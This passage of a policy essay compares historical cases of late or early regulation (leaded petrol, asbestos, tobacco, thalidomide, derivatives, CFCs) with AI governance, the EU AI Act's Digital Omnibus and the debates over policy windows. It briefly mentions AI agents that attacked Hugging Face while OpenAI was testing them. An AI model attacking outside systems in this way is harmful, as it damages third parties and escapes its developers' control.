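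The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered cuts in the amount of lead in petrol in 1973. The manufacturers sued, and in 1976 an appeals court upheld the rule, saying that regulation under the Clean Air Act "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". General Motors had changed sides by then, because lead ruined the catalytic converters it was fitting to its cars to meet other pollution rules. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead level fell by 37%. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

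*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total, an average of 2.6 per person, and 5.9 for people born in the late 1960s. The estimate covers lead from every source. Exposure figures before 1976 are projected from petrol sales because nobody had taken nationally representative blood samples.

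Refusing to ban leaded gasoline in 1926 was defensible on the evidence then available. Dropping the follow-up research was much harder to defend, because the research would have cost little and might have brought the 1973 rule forward by decades.

### Asbestos and tobacco

In 1898, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later, a London doctor saw a 33-year-old man who said he was the last survivor of ten people in his workroom. The doctor told a government inquiry in 1906 that factories were now doing more to control dust, and the inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. Gee and Greenberg point out in *Asbestos* that nobody checked the man's story. By 1918, American and Canadian insurers had seen enough evidence of harm to refuse cover to asbestos workers.

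A government study published in 1930 found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. Britain issued the world's first asbestos dust rules the next year, but inspectors brought only two prosecutions before 1969. The rules also covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out the insulation workers and other users who often faced greater danger.

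Evidence about cancer was slower to arrive. Lung cancer typically appeared 20 to 25 years after a worker's first exposure to asbestos, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, after about 40. By then factories had usually reduced their dust, so nobody could say what risk current workers faced. The industry also tried to hide what researchers found. The epidemiologist Richard Doll discovered that long-serving workers at one company had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, and its directors tried to stop him from publishing the result in 1955.

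Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. Gee and Greenberg estimated that asbestos would likely cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the following 35 years. In the United States, the EPA spent ten years preparing a broad ban, which it issued in 1989, and a court threw out most of it in 1991. The EPA issued a narrower ban in 2024. The same court dismissed every challenge to that ban in November 2026 because no challenger had shown a right to sue (Judge Engelhardt, *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, 2026). The ban does not cover asbestos already in buildings, according to Gelman's *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (2026).

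Missing evidence explains much less of the delay with tobacco. In 1950, Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a large study linking smoking to lung cancer, as did a major American study, and other kinds of research soon supported the link. In January 1954, American cigarette companies ran newspaper advertisements saying there was no proof, and they set up a research committee that helped keep the question open for decades. In 1965, a cancer doctor was still telling Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", in testimony that Casper and colleagues quote. An internal memo at one company in 1969 included the line "Doubt is our product". A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the companies had conspired to deceive the public.

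Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets from 1966 and took cigarette advertisements off television and radio in 1971. It did not let the FDA regulate tobacco products until 2009. The Surgeon General estimated in 2014 that smoking, including second-hand smoke, had killed more than 20 million Americans since 1964. Earlier rules would not have saved all of them, since over 40% of American adults smoked in 1965 and nicotine is addictive. Politicians also had reasons to hesitate, including tobacco taxes, farmers and smokers' votes.

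### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

A West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in October 1957 and promoted it as exceptionally safe. Many pregnant women took it for nausea. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to missing or shortened limbs in newborns, and the company withdrew it in West Germany within two weeks. The drug had already harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom died. Until 1978, West Germany did not require companies to prove that new medicines were safe and effective.

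The United States largely escaped the birth defects caused by thalidomide because a 1938 law already required evidence that a drug was safe before it went on sale. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly rejected the thalidomide application as inadequate. She had also read a letter in a British medical journal that connected the drug with nerve damage. But the law barely controlled experimental use, and doctors gave thalidomide to about 20,000 Americans. The FDA later counted 17 affected births.

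Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of high prices, and had introduced a reform bill in 1961. A Senate committee had removed much of it by the time the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress then restored and strengthened the bill, passed it unanimously, and sent it to President Kennedy within three months. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked, the FDA had to approve it explicitly, and researchers generally had to get patients' consent.

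Kefauver's draft bill let Congress act quickly after thalidomide, but it also shaped what Congress passed. Thalidomide's problem was safety, yet the law required proof that drugs were effective because Kefauver had wanted that before the disaster. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had more than halved the flow of new drugs. Critics replied that the flow was already falling before 1962. A ready-made bill is therefore most useful if its drafters have thought about the likely disaster as well as the reform they already wanted.

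### Over-the-counter derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. Two parties can arrange one privately, or "over the counter", instead of trading it on an exchange. In 1994 the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) warned of serious gaps in the supervision of this market.

In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, under Brooksley Born, published a paper asking whether the over-the-counter derivatives market needed new rules, but proposed none. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission objected publicly the same day. They reasonably worried that an inquiry might cast doubt on whether courts would enforce many existing contracts, whose legal status was already uncertain. They also feared that business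 would move abroad. That autumn a hedge fund with huge derivatives positions nearly collapsed, and banks had to rescue it. Congress still blocked new rules from the commission for several months, and in December 2000 it passed a law that exempted most of the market from regulation.

The face value of over-the-counter derivatives grew from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to more than $670 trillion in mid-2008, although face value greatly overstates the money at risk. The insurer AIG had sold protection against defaults on mortgage securities without setting aside enough money to pay. In September 2008 the government rescued it with an $85 billion loan, and its total commitment later reached about $182 billion. A 2010 law required traders to report their contracts and pass many of them through clearing houses, which stand between the two parties and collect collateral. Compulsory clearing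 began in 2013.

Economists still disagree about how much of the financial crisis derivatives caused. The official inquiry called the 2000 law a key turning point, while dissenting members put more weight on other causes, such as housing policy and cheap credit. But regulators in 2008 did not know who owed what to whom, and reporting rules could have given them that information. When Congress passed the 2000 law, it gave up much of its power to act later and a way to find out whether it needed to act.

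### Social media

Social media is still a disputed example of late regulation. By 2017 some psychologists were warning that it harmed teenagers' mental health, and most American teenagers already used it. In 2021 a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, released internal research in which some girls said that Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. In December 2025 Australia began requiring platforms to prevent under-16s from holding accounts.

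Heavy users of social media tend to be less happy, but the link is small in many studies, and it may exist because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that such studies miss the main effect, because a teenager who quits alone still lives among friends who haven't. Social media companies hold much of the data that could help settle whether their products harm teenagers.

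### The Montreal Protocol

Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded petrol, also helped invent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences forecast an eventual ozone loss of about 16%, but in 1984 it forecast only 2 to 4%, which made the threat seem less worrying. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted.

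Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. They agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Firm evidence that CFCs were responsible came within months. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their date forward to 1996. Scientists now expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

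Several things made this possible:

- **Substitutes were within reach.** They were not yet ready for most refrigerators in 1987. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its research on them when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it when regulation looked likely again. In 1986 it said that it could have substitutes in about five years if there was a market for them.
- **There were few producers.** A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the large ones could expect to sell the replacements too.
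- **Revision was part of the treaty.** Expert panels had to review the evidence at least every four years. A large majority of members could then tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change bound everyone without a new round of ratification.
- **Staying out had a cost.** Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. From 1990 a fund also helped poorer countries pay for the change.

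DuPont behaved very differently over lead than over CFCs. Needleman recalls a DuPont representative telling him, at a dinner with a good deal of wine, that the company would not spend $100 million on a safer additive because it expected petrol sales to level off. This is one man's recollection, but it fits what happened with CFCs. Companies develop a substitute when they expect a market for it, and a credible rule can create that market.

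### Missing evidence and suppressed evidence

| Case | First credible warning | Effective rules | What was missing | What industry suppressed or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1922 | 1973 rule, upheld in 1976 | Effects of low doses on children | Government research, through a veto; later Patterson's findings |
| Asbestos (Britain) | 1898 | 1931, barely enforced; stronger in 1969; full ban in 1999 | Cancers that took 20 to 40 years to appear | Doll's findings |
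| Tobacco (US) | 1950 | Partial from 1966; federal regulator in 2009 | Little after the mid-1950s | That smoking causes cancer |
| Thalidomide (US) | 1960 for nerve damage, 1961 for birth defects | 1962 | Studies of its effects in pregnancy | Reports of nerve damage |
| Derivatives (US) | 1994 | 2010 law; clearing from 2013 | Who owed what to whom | The need for an inquiry |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1987 treaty, in force in 1989 | The size of the loss and the cause of the hole | The theory, until the late 1980s |

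Waiting helps with missing evidence only if somebody is collecting it. Governments learned a great deal during thirteen years of delay on ozone because scientists kept measuring the ozone layer. They learned very little about lead in the forty years after 1926, since the people doing the research had a commercial interest in its use. When a company already has the evidence and hides it, more time mainly benefits the company, and a government needs the power to demand documents more than another study.

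### False alarms

Historians chose these cases because the warnings proved right, but an official in 1922 or 1974 could not know which warnings would. All the case studies in the European Environment Agency's first volume were about failures to act. Its editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable, so the second volume includes a review of the question, *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner).

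Researchers collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and agreed that four were. The most instructive is swine flu. In January 1976, a new strain resembling the 1918 pandemic virus infected soldiers at an American army base and killed one. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, at a cost of $135 million. About 40 million people got the vaccine, the epidemic never came, and some people died from side effects. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. Officials thought distribution would then take too long, so they acted on weak evidence.

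The other three were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and the planting of extra corn to guard against a blight that did not return. Hansen and Tickner classed about a third of the 88 as real risks and another third as unresolved. The rest included scares that led to no regulation and cases where avoiding one risk created another.

They conclude that false alarms are "few and far between", but their method makes false alarms hard to find. A case counted as one only if regulators had acted and there was strong evidence that the suspected risk did not exist. An absurdly strict rule against a small but real risk would not count. If half of the unresolved cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 19. The figure of four out of 88 also doesn't give the chance that a new warning is wrong, because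 the 88 cases are a collection of critics' complaints, not a sample of all warnings.

Mobile phones offer a fairer test because the agency gave its warning in advance. Needleman and Gee mention that it warned in 2007, 2009 and 2011 that phones might cause head cancers. Hansen and Tickner listed phones among the unresolved cases. In 2024 a review for the World Health Organization found that phones probably do not cause brain cancer, so the warning now looks like a false alarm. It placed little burden on people where governments only advised them to use a headset.

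### How far the cases apply to AI

AI has also had false alarms. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the full version nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by current standards. Anyone who cites leaded petrol to support an AI rule should also explain why the present warning is more like Henderson's than like OpenAI's.

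The closest parallel is the company's control over the evidence. In 1924, Ethyl could veto government research, whereas OpenAI could only remove non-public information from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. That is a big improvement, but the public still depends on what the company chose to let METR publish.

The comparison with AI is weaker on the speed of harm. Lead and asbestos injured people slowly, and exposure began to fall after rules were introduced, even though they came late. Companion chatbots might cause harm in a similar way. A cyberattack by AI agents shows up in days, so evidence would not take forty years to emerge, but there may also be much less time to respond.

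Frontier AI has few producers, as CFCs did when the Montreal Protocol was signed, and governments could copy the treaty's scientific reviews and its procedure for tightening limits. But AI has no equivalent of the substitutes that replaced CFCs, because nobody can yet offer a model that is as capable as the best ones and demonstrably safe. A country that limits its AI may also fear giving a rival a military advantage, which was not a concern with CFCs.

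## How early rules become hard to change, and the case of the EU AI Act

The harm from an early mistake depends on how long it lasts. American officials began relaxing the gene-splicing guidelines after two and a half years, while Britain applied an 1865 law for traction engines to cars until 1896. One reason rules outlive their usefulness is lock-in, which means that a rule, or the absence of one, has become hard to change because people and institutions have adapted to it.

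### How a rule becomes locked in

Companies that have already paid to comply with a rule may prefer to keep it, so that their competitors have to pay too. In 2018 American power companies asked the Environmental Protection Agency to leave its 2012 limits on mercury emissions in place, because they had already spent more than $18 billion to comply.

Some firms depend on a rule for their income. Makers of tax software in the United States have lobbied for years against free, government-run filing systems, which would take away many of their customers. A law that required outside audits of AI systems would create an industry of auditors with a similar interest in keeping it. Large AI companies might also come to like a rule whose fixed costs are harder for small rivals to bear.

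Agencies tend to outlast the problem they were created for. Congress founded the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate railways and later extended its authority to lorries. Congress removed most of these controls in 1980 but did not abolish the agency until the end of 1995. An agency's legal mandate also defines which problems its staff are responsible for, so they may overlook a new danger that falls outside it.

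Court rulings fix the meaning of a law's words. In 1996 Congress protected websites from most liability for what their users post. A year later an appeals court read that protection very broadly. Other courts followed, and companies built social media relying on that reading. The provision is still largely intact, although Donald Trump and Joe Biden have both called for its repeal.

Other countries may copy a rule. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI that resembles the EU's "high-risk" one. If the EU changes its category, South Korea's stays the same until its legislature changes it, and companies that sell in both places have to follow two versions. Governments that hoped to set a world standard may also be reluctant to admit that it needs to change.

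Finally, amending a law reopens the negotiations that produced it. In the EU, the Commission has to propose the amendment, and both the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have to agree. Anyone who lost an argument the first time can raise it again, so even people who dislike part of a law may prefer not to amend it. Shortly before the Commission proposed changing the AI Act in 2025, civil society groups and trade unions urged it to halt any attempt to reopen the law, as Niestadt (2026) recounts in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament.

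### How the absence of a rule becomes locked in

Having no rule can be just as hard to reverse, because people come to depend on the technology. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Investors also fund data centres and companies on the assumption that the law will stay roughly as it is, and they lose money if it doesn't.

The companies that make a technology also gain political influence as they grow. The digital industry spent €97 million on lobbying EU institutions in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to figures from two campaign groups reported in Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). In *The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations points out that large technology companies have also repeatedly threatened to withdraw services from whole regions, and it expects AI companies to use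 this tactic more.

A company's threat to withdraw a service works better once people depend on it. In February 2021, Facebook blocked news for its Australian users for about a week over a bill that would make it pay publishers, and the government amended the bill. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he took this back within days. A similar threat would be harder to ignore if European hospitals and tax offices ran on OpenAI's models.

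Entrenchment is a reason to act early when a technology spreads fast and is hard to withdraw, but not a reason to write detailed rules early, because a rule based on a wrong guess also becomes hard to change.

### The AI Act from 2021 to 2028

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal classified AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put strict duties on high-risk uses, such as choosing between job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Providers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, check their training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Most other uses carried few duties or none.

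OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later. National governments were already discussing general-purpose AI, and within a week they agreed on a position that would extend some of the duties for high-risk systems to it, with the details to follow. In June 2023 the Parliament asked for separate duties on the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for models that autumn, partly to protect young European AI companies, but negotiators reached a deal on 9 December (European Commission, 2024).

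The final Act therefore has a separate set of duties for general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Developers must meet transparency and copyright requirements. Developers of models that exceed a compute threshold of 10^25 operations must also notify the Commission and ensure their models are safe and secure, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) explains.

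In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The table gives the main dates, most of which also appear in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force |
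| 2 February 2025 | First bans and a duty to train staff in AI begin |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the Omnibus |
| 27 July 2026 | Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement and most transparency duties begin |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-made sexual images of real people without consent, and of child abuse, begin |
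| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products begin (originally 2 August 2027) |

On the current timetable, the core of the 2021 proposal will start to apply more than six and a half years after the Commission made it.

### What the drafters got wrong about the technology

Their main mistake was to assume that an AI system has a purpose its maker can state in advance. The Act still defines "intended purpose" as the use a provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. That definition suits a program for ranking job applicants, but not a model that can rank applicants, write poetry and look for flaws in software, depending on what the customer asks.

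The separate duties for models corrected much of this before the Act became law, so the long negotiations helped in one respect. If the EU had passed the 2021 text within a year, it would have had to amend the law almost immediately. The final Act regulates AI both by how it is used and by the underlying model.

The drafters also expected most of the danger to begin when a product goes on sale. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, except for tests in real-world conditions. This is sensible for a hiring program, which can't harm an applicant until an employer uses it. It works poorly for systems that can cause harm during testing, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was still testing them. The Act's duties for the most powerful models may cover some of this activity, so the gap is probably smaller than the exemption alone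 would leave.

### What slipped for lack of standards

The Act states the duties for high-risk systems in general terms. A provider must make its system accurate and robust, for example, but the Act doesn't specify how to measure either. The EU leaves such details to harmonised standards, which committees of experts write at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but those that do are presumed to comply with the law. Without the standards, each company has to work out for itself what an inspector will accept.

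In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the AI standards by the end of April 2025. They missed that date by more than a year. The standards specialist Adam Leon Smith blames the delay on the complexity of the subject, limited resources and the need for consensus on one of Europe's largest and most diverse standards committees. According to a presentation on the Council of the EU's website, many of the experts had also never drafted a standard before.

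In October 2025 the standards bodies decided that a draft could skip its final vote if the earlier consultation went well. They called this "an exceptional and temporary measure" in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first standard, on quality management, came out on 30 July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), three days before the original deadline for the high-risk duties. It did not yet give companies the legal presumption because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first has to check a standard against the Act.

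The first standard came a little over three years after the request, which is about how long international standards usually take, but the Commission had allowed less than two. Many governments also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the national authorities that would enforce the Act. In the Omnibus, EU lawmakers cite both delays as their reasons for moving the high-risk dates.

The Commission first proposed that the high-risk duties begin 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other aids were ready, and no later than December 2027 and August 2028. The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates and chose the latest ones the Commission had allowed. Companies now know when the duties will begin, but the duties will not start sooner even if the standards are finished early. Fixed dates also remove an incentive for companies, which help write the standards, to delay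 their own duties by working slowly.

### What held

The duties for general-purpose models began on time in August 2025. ActuIA's *New Milestone for the AI Act* (2025) reports that about fifty companies had asked the EU to "stop the clock". The Commission kept to its timetable, however, and published a voluntary code of practice that July to help developers comply. Although these models were newer than the original proposal, their duties were ready sooner than those for hiring programs.

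One reason is that the Commission organised the drafting of the code itself instead of waiting for a standards committee to agree. It also had far fewer companies to deal with, and the first duties were mostly about documents. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The first bans also took effect on time, and the Omnibus left the Act's basic structure alone. DLA Piper (2026) describes the Omnibus as neither a suspension of the Act nor a wholesale deregulation. It strengthened enforcement in places. The Commission's AI Office gained sole responsibility for most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, with powers to inspect premises and demand access to those systems.

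### Two readings of the postponement

One reading is that the EU acted too early. Before the Omnibus, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, warned that the Act might be premature, might commit institutions to a course that didn't match how AI developed, and might be hard to amend. The late standards give this reading some support, as do the Commission's cost estimates. According to Niestadt, the Commission originally estimated that a company would have to spend at most €10,000 on compliance, and its staff later acknowledged that several of their cost estimates could be too low.

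The duty to train staff in AI is another example. It had applied since February 2025, but the Omnibus weakened it. Companies now have to support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any particular level. The Commission had wanted to shift the duty entirely to governments, and expected this to account for more than half of the €429.5 million a year that its proposals might save. The reason for the change seems to be that lawmakers adopted a broad duty without a good idea of its cost, since late standards can't explain it.

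The other interpretation is that the delay was a result of lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals for its wider package of digital reforms with large technology companies' requests and finds many similarities. It concludes that the Commission appears to have given in to pressure from the companies. The timing gives this view some support, because the Commission refused to delay the Act in July 2025 but proposed postponing the high-risk duties four months later.

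However, similar wording doesn't show that lobbying caused the change. Small-business groups and the EU's Economic and Social Committee also wanted the high-risk dates to depend on the standards, and the standards were late. The Council and the Parliament rejected some of what industry wanted, such as ending registration for systems that a provider judges not to be high-risk.

The lobbying argument is stronger on the question of who gained from the delay. Under the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus confirmed that one unit sold before the deadline exempts every later unit of the same model. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting the high-risk duties, whereas under the old dates it would have had to comply from the start. Systems meant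 for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Most software changes often, so many of these exemptions may not last, but providers now have a reason to avoid redesigning old systems. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that the EU's data protection authorities had warned against long periods in which high-risk systems could reach the market before the rules applied.

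Late standards are probably enough to explain why the EU postponed the high-risk duties, but they don't explain the weaker training duty or the decision to move AI in machinery out of the Act into separate machinery rules. Those changes fit the EU's wider campaign to make its companies more competitive by cutting regulation, which the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces to a call from national leaders in 2024. Both explanations are therefore partly right. To avoid the same trouble, a government should allow realistic time for standards before it sets a deadline. If it still has to postpone, it could limit the exemption for systems sold during the delay.

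### How locked in the Act was

The Omnibus counts against the strongest claims about lock-in. The EU amended a law that people had called difficult to amend in just over eight months, compared with more than three years for the original. The Parliament's committees backed their version by 101 votes to 9. Lawmakers also added bans on AI-made sexual images while loosening other duties.

But conditions were unusually favourable. The high-risk duties had not begun, so few companies had finished paying for compliance, no court had interpreted the duties, and assessors had little business to lose. There was also a deadline, because the duties would otherwise have come into force without the standards. The Omnibus took effect six days before that deadline. The Commission saved time by not carrying out a separate impact assessment, on the grounds that the changes were technical, which some critics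 disputed.

A second proposal from the same day in November 2025 offers a rough comparison. It would amend the EU's rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity, including its main data protection law, which has applied since 2018. It was still going through the legislative process when the AI proposal passed at the end of June. Its slower progress fits the idea that a law becomes harder to change as companies, courts and regulators get used to it. However, the data proposal also covers more laws and is very controversial, so the age of the data protection law is not the only possible explanation.

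Lawmakers changed dates, definitions and the size of some burdens, but they still classified AI systems by use, an approach that ChatGPT had called into question. The details of an early law may stay easy to change for some years after its basic structure becomes fixed. If so, drafters should take the most care over that structure, meaning whom the law covers and what triggers its duties.

Amending a law so late also rewards companies that waited to comply, since those that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to. Some companies will now put off preparing because they expect another postponement before December 2027, and if enough of them do, they will have a strong argument for one.

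### China's faster rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, dealt with the same surprise much faster. On 25 November 2022 it issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for technology that generates or alters text, images, audio and video. Among other things, the rules required providers to label synthetic content. ChatGPT came out five days later. Neuillé (2025) argues in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation* that ChatGPT made the rules inadequate and their terminology obsolete.

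The regulator published a draft of new rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect 32 months after the release. Neuillé's account is a little too critical of the regulator's first set of rules, which already covered programs that answer questions in conversation. The regulator could add to these rules in 2023 without starting again, and the new rules refer back to the earlier ones for the labelling of images and video.

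Acting early is less risky when a government can change its rules quickly, because mistakes don't last as long. A flawed rule that costs companies €100 million a year will cost them €75 million in total if the regulator corrects it in nine months, but €500 million if the correction takes five years. Waiting is also less risky, since a government that can write a rule in a few months can watch a technology for longer before acting. Timing matters most for slow governments, because acting too early and waiting too long both do more harm when rules take years to write or correct.

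China's regulator is fast partly because it can issue such rules without a legislative vote and companies have little chance of challenging them in court. This sometimes helps companies. The April 2023 draft would have made providers responsible for the truth of their systems' output, but after companies and academics objected, the final version required only effective measures to improve accuracy. However, the same rules require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and the regulator can tighten censorship within months, just as it can correct its mistakes.

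## Political windows, failed attempts and backlash

A government can have good evidence and a well-drafted rule but lack the votes to pass it. Political support comes and goes, so advocates must decide whether to push for a law at the first opportunity or wait for a better one. They disagree mainly about how much harm a failed attempt does.

### How policy windows open and close

A policy window is a short period in which a recognized problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of these windows in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He found that the three develop largely independently. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and elections and public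 opinion change what politicians want.

Some windows open predictably, such as when a new government takes office or an old law expires. Others follow a disaster. Kingdon thought windows close when people believe they have dealt with the problem, or when they try, fail and don't want to spend more effort on it. He thought windows can also close because the event that opened them fades from the news, the officials who cared leave, or nobody has a proposal ready.

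In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied disasters that suddenly draw attention to a problem, which he called focusing events. Their effect depended a lot on whether an organised group was ready to use them. Earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention in Congress than hurricanes did, because scientists and engineers were already pressing for earthquake safety. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for well over a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989, and it passed a law in August 1990.

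Many disasters produce no law, or not the one that advocates wanted. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later, a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin studied 25 years of state laws in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020). In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in the state where it happened introduced about 15% more gun bills. The number of gun laws passed did not change significantly in states with Democratic-controlled legislatures, but the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions rose by 75% in states with Republican-controlled ones.

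It is hard to estimate how often disasters lead to laws, because researchers tend to study the disasters that people remember. But the gun study suggests that a disaster mostly reinforces what the people in power already wanted to do. Attention can also last for years without leading to regulation. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports that the journalist Casey Newton compared AI with social media, which Congress never meaningfully regulated despite a long debate after the 2016 election, leaving the matter to judges and juries.

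### Leicht's case against the early push

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 opened a window for AI policy. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Anton Leicht (2024) argued that safety advocates attempted more than this window allowed. He wrote two months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, when Donald Trump had just won the presidential election and looked likely to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI.

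Leicht thought the risks were real but that the attempt to regulate them so early had three costs:

- **Credibility.** Restrictive rules need a vivid justification, and listeners remember the frightening scenario and forget the caveats. Some advocates had stressed AI-designed pathogens, and they lost standing when later evidence suggested that the current risk was limited.
- **Popularity.** A rule against a future danger imposes paperwork now and makes nobody's life noticeably better for years.
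- **Organised opposition.** SB 1047's critics mostly kept opposing it even after its author made concessions. Next time they would already know one another and which arguments worked.

He would have used the window to build, fund and legally protect bodies like the AI safety institutes, which met much less resistance. Their recommendations would then carry weight when the danger became more concrete. He conceded that advocates should have pushed harder if they believed 2022 to 2024 was their only chance. He also conceded that his argument is weaker if AI capabilities jump, because there may then be no medium-sized accident to open a second window.

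### Green-Lowe's case for pushing now

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a small lobbying group called the Center for AI Policy, replied to this kind of argument in 2025. He thought enough was known to justify some basic measures, chiefly requiring a company to get a second opinion from an auditor, insurer, regulator or legally protected employee before releasing a billion-dollar model. He put the cost of his group's strict version at about $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion for the industry. If it gave a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life is worth $1 million, the expected benefit would be $1 trillion.

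He argued that serious opposition appears whenever someone introduces a serious bill, so delaying the bill only delays the opposition. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, so they would notice such a bill. He also argued that advocates who stayed quiet would be criticised for withholding a warning and would not get better at politics without practising it.

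Green-Lowe accepted that rude or partisan advocacy can do harm. He proposed endorsing only bills with sponsors from both parties, and he criticised advocates who had worked through the Biden White House instead. He worried most about time. In May 2025 he estimated that even a bill with massive support would not produce working rules until about October 2027. If advocates first had to build a mass movement, it would take until 2030, and by then AI companies might be too powerful to regulate.

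His essay also asked donors to double or triple the budgets of advocacy groups like his own, so he had an interest in the conclusion. The cost estimate is useful, but the $1 trillion depends entirely on a probability he assumed. He argues persuasively that lobbyists would have resisted SB 1047 in any year. He doesn't really answer Leicht's point that opponents also learn from a fight, although supporters do too.

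### What a failed attempt has to cost

Let p be the chance that an attempt now succeeds, q the chance that a later attempt would succeed if nobody tried now, and b how much a failure now would lower that later chance. Trying now, and again later if necessary, succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)(q − b), while waiting succeeds with probability q. Trying now is better if p is greater than b / (1 − q + b).

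Suppose a later attempt has a 50% chance of success. If a failure now would reduce that to 40%, an early attempt needs about a 17% chance of success to be worth making. If a failure would reduce it to 20%, the early attempt needs a 37.5% chance. If a failure would improve the later chance, because the idea becomes familiar and drafters learn what to fix, then trying now is always better.

The formula gives early and late laws the same value, which Leicht would dispute for rules about systems that don't exist yet. It is still useful because it isolates the main disagreement, which is over b. Leicht thinks b is large, while Green-Lowe thinks it is about zero or negative for competent bipartisan advocacy.

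### Crying wolf

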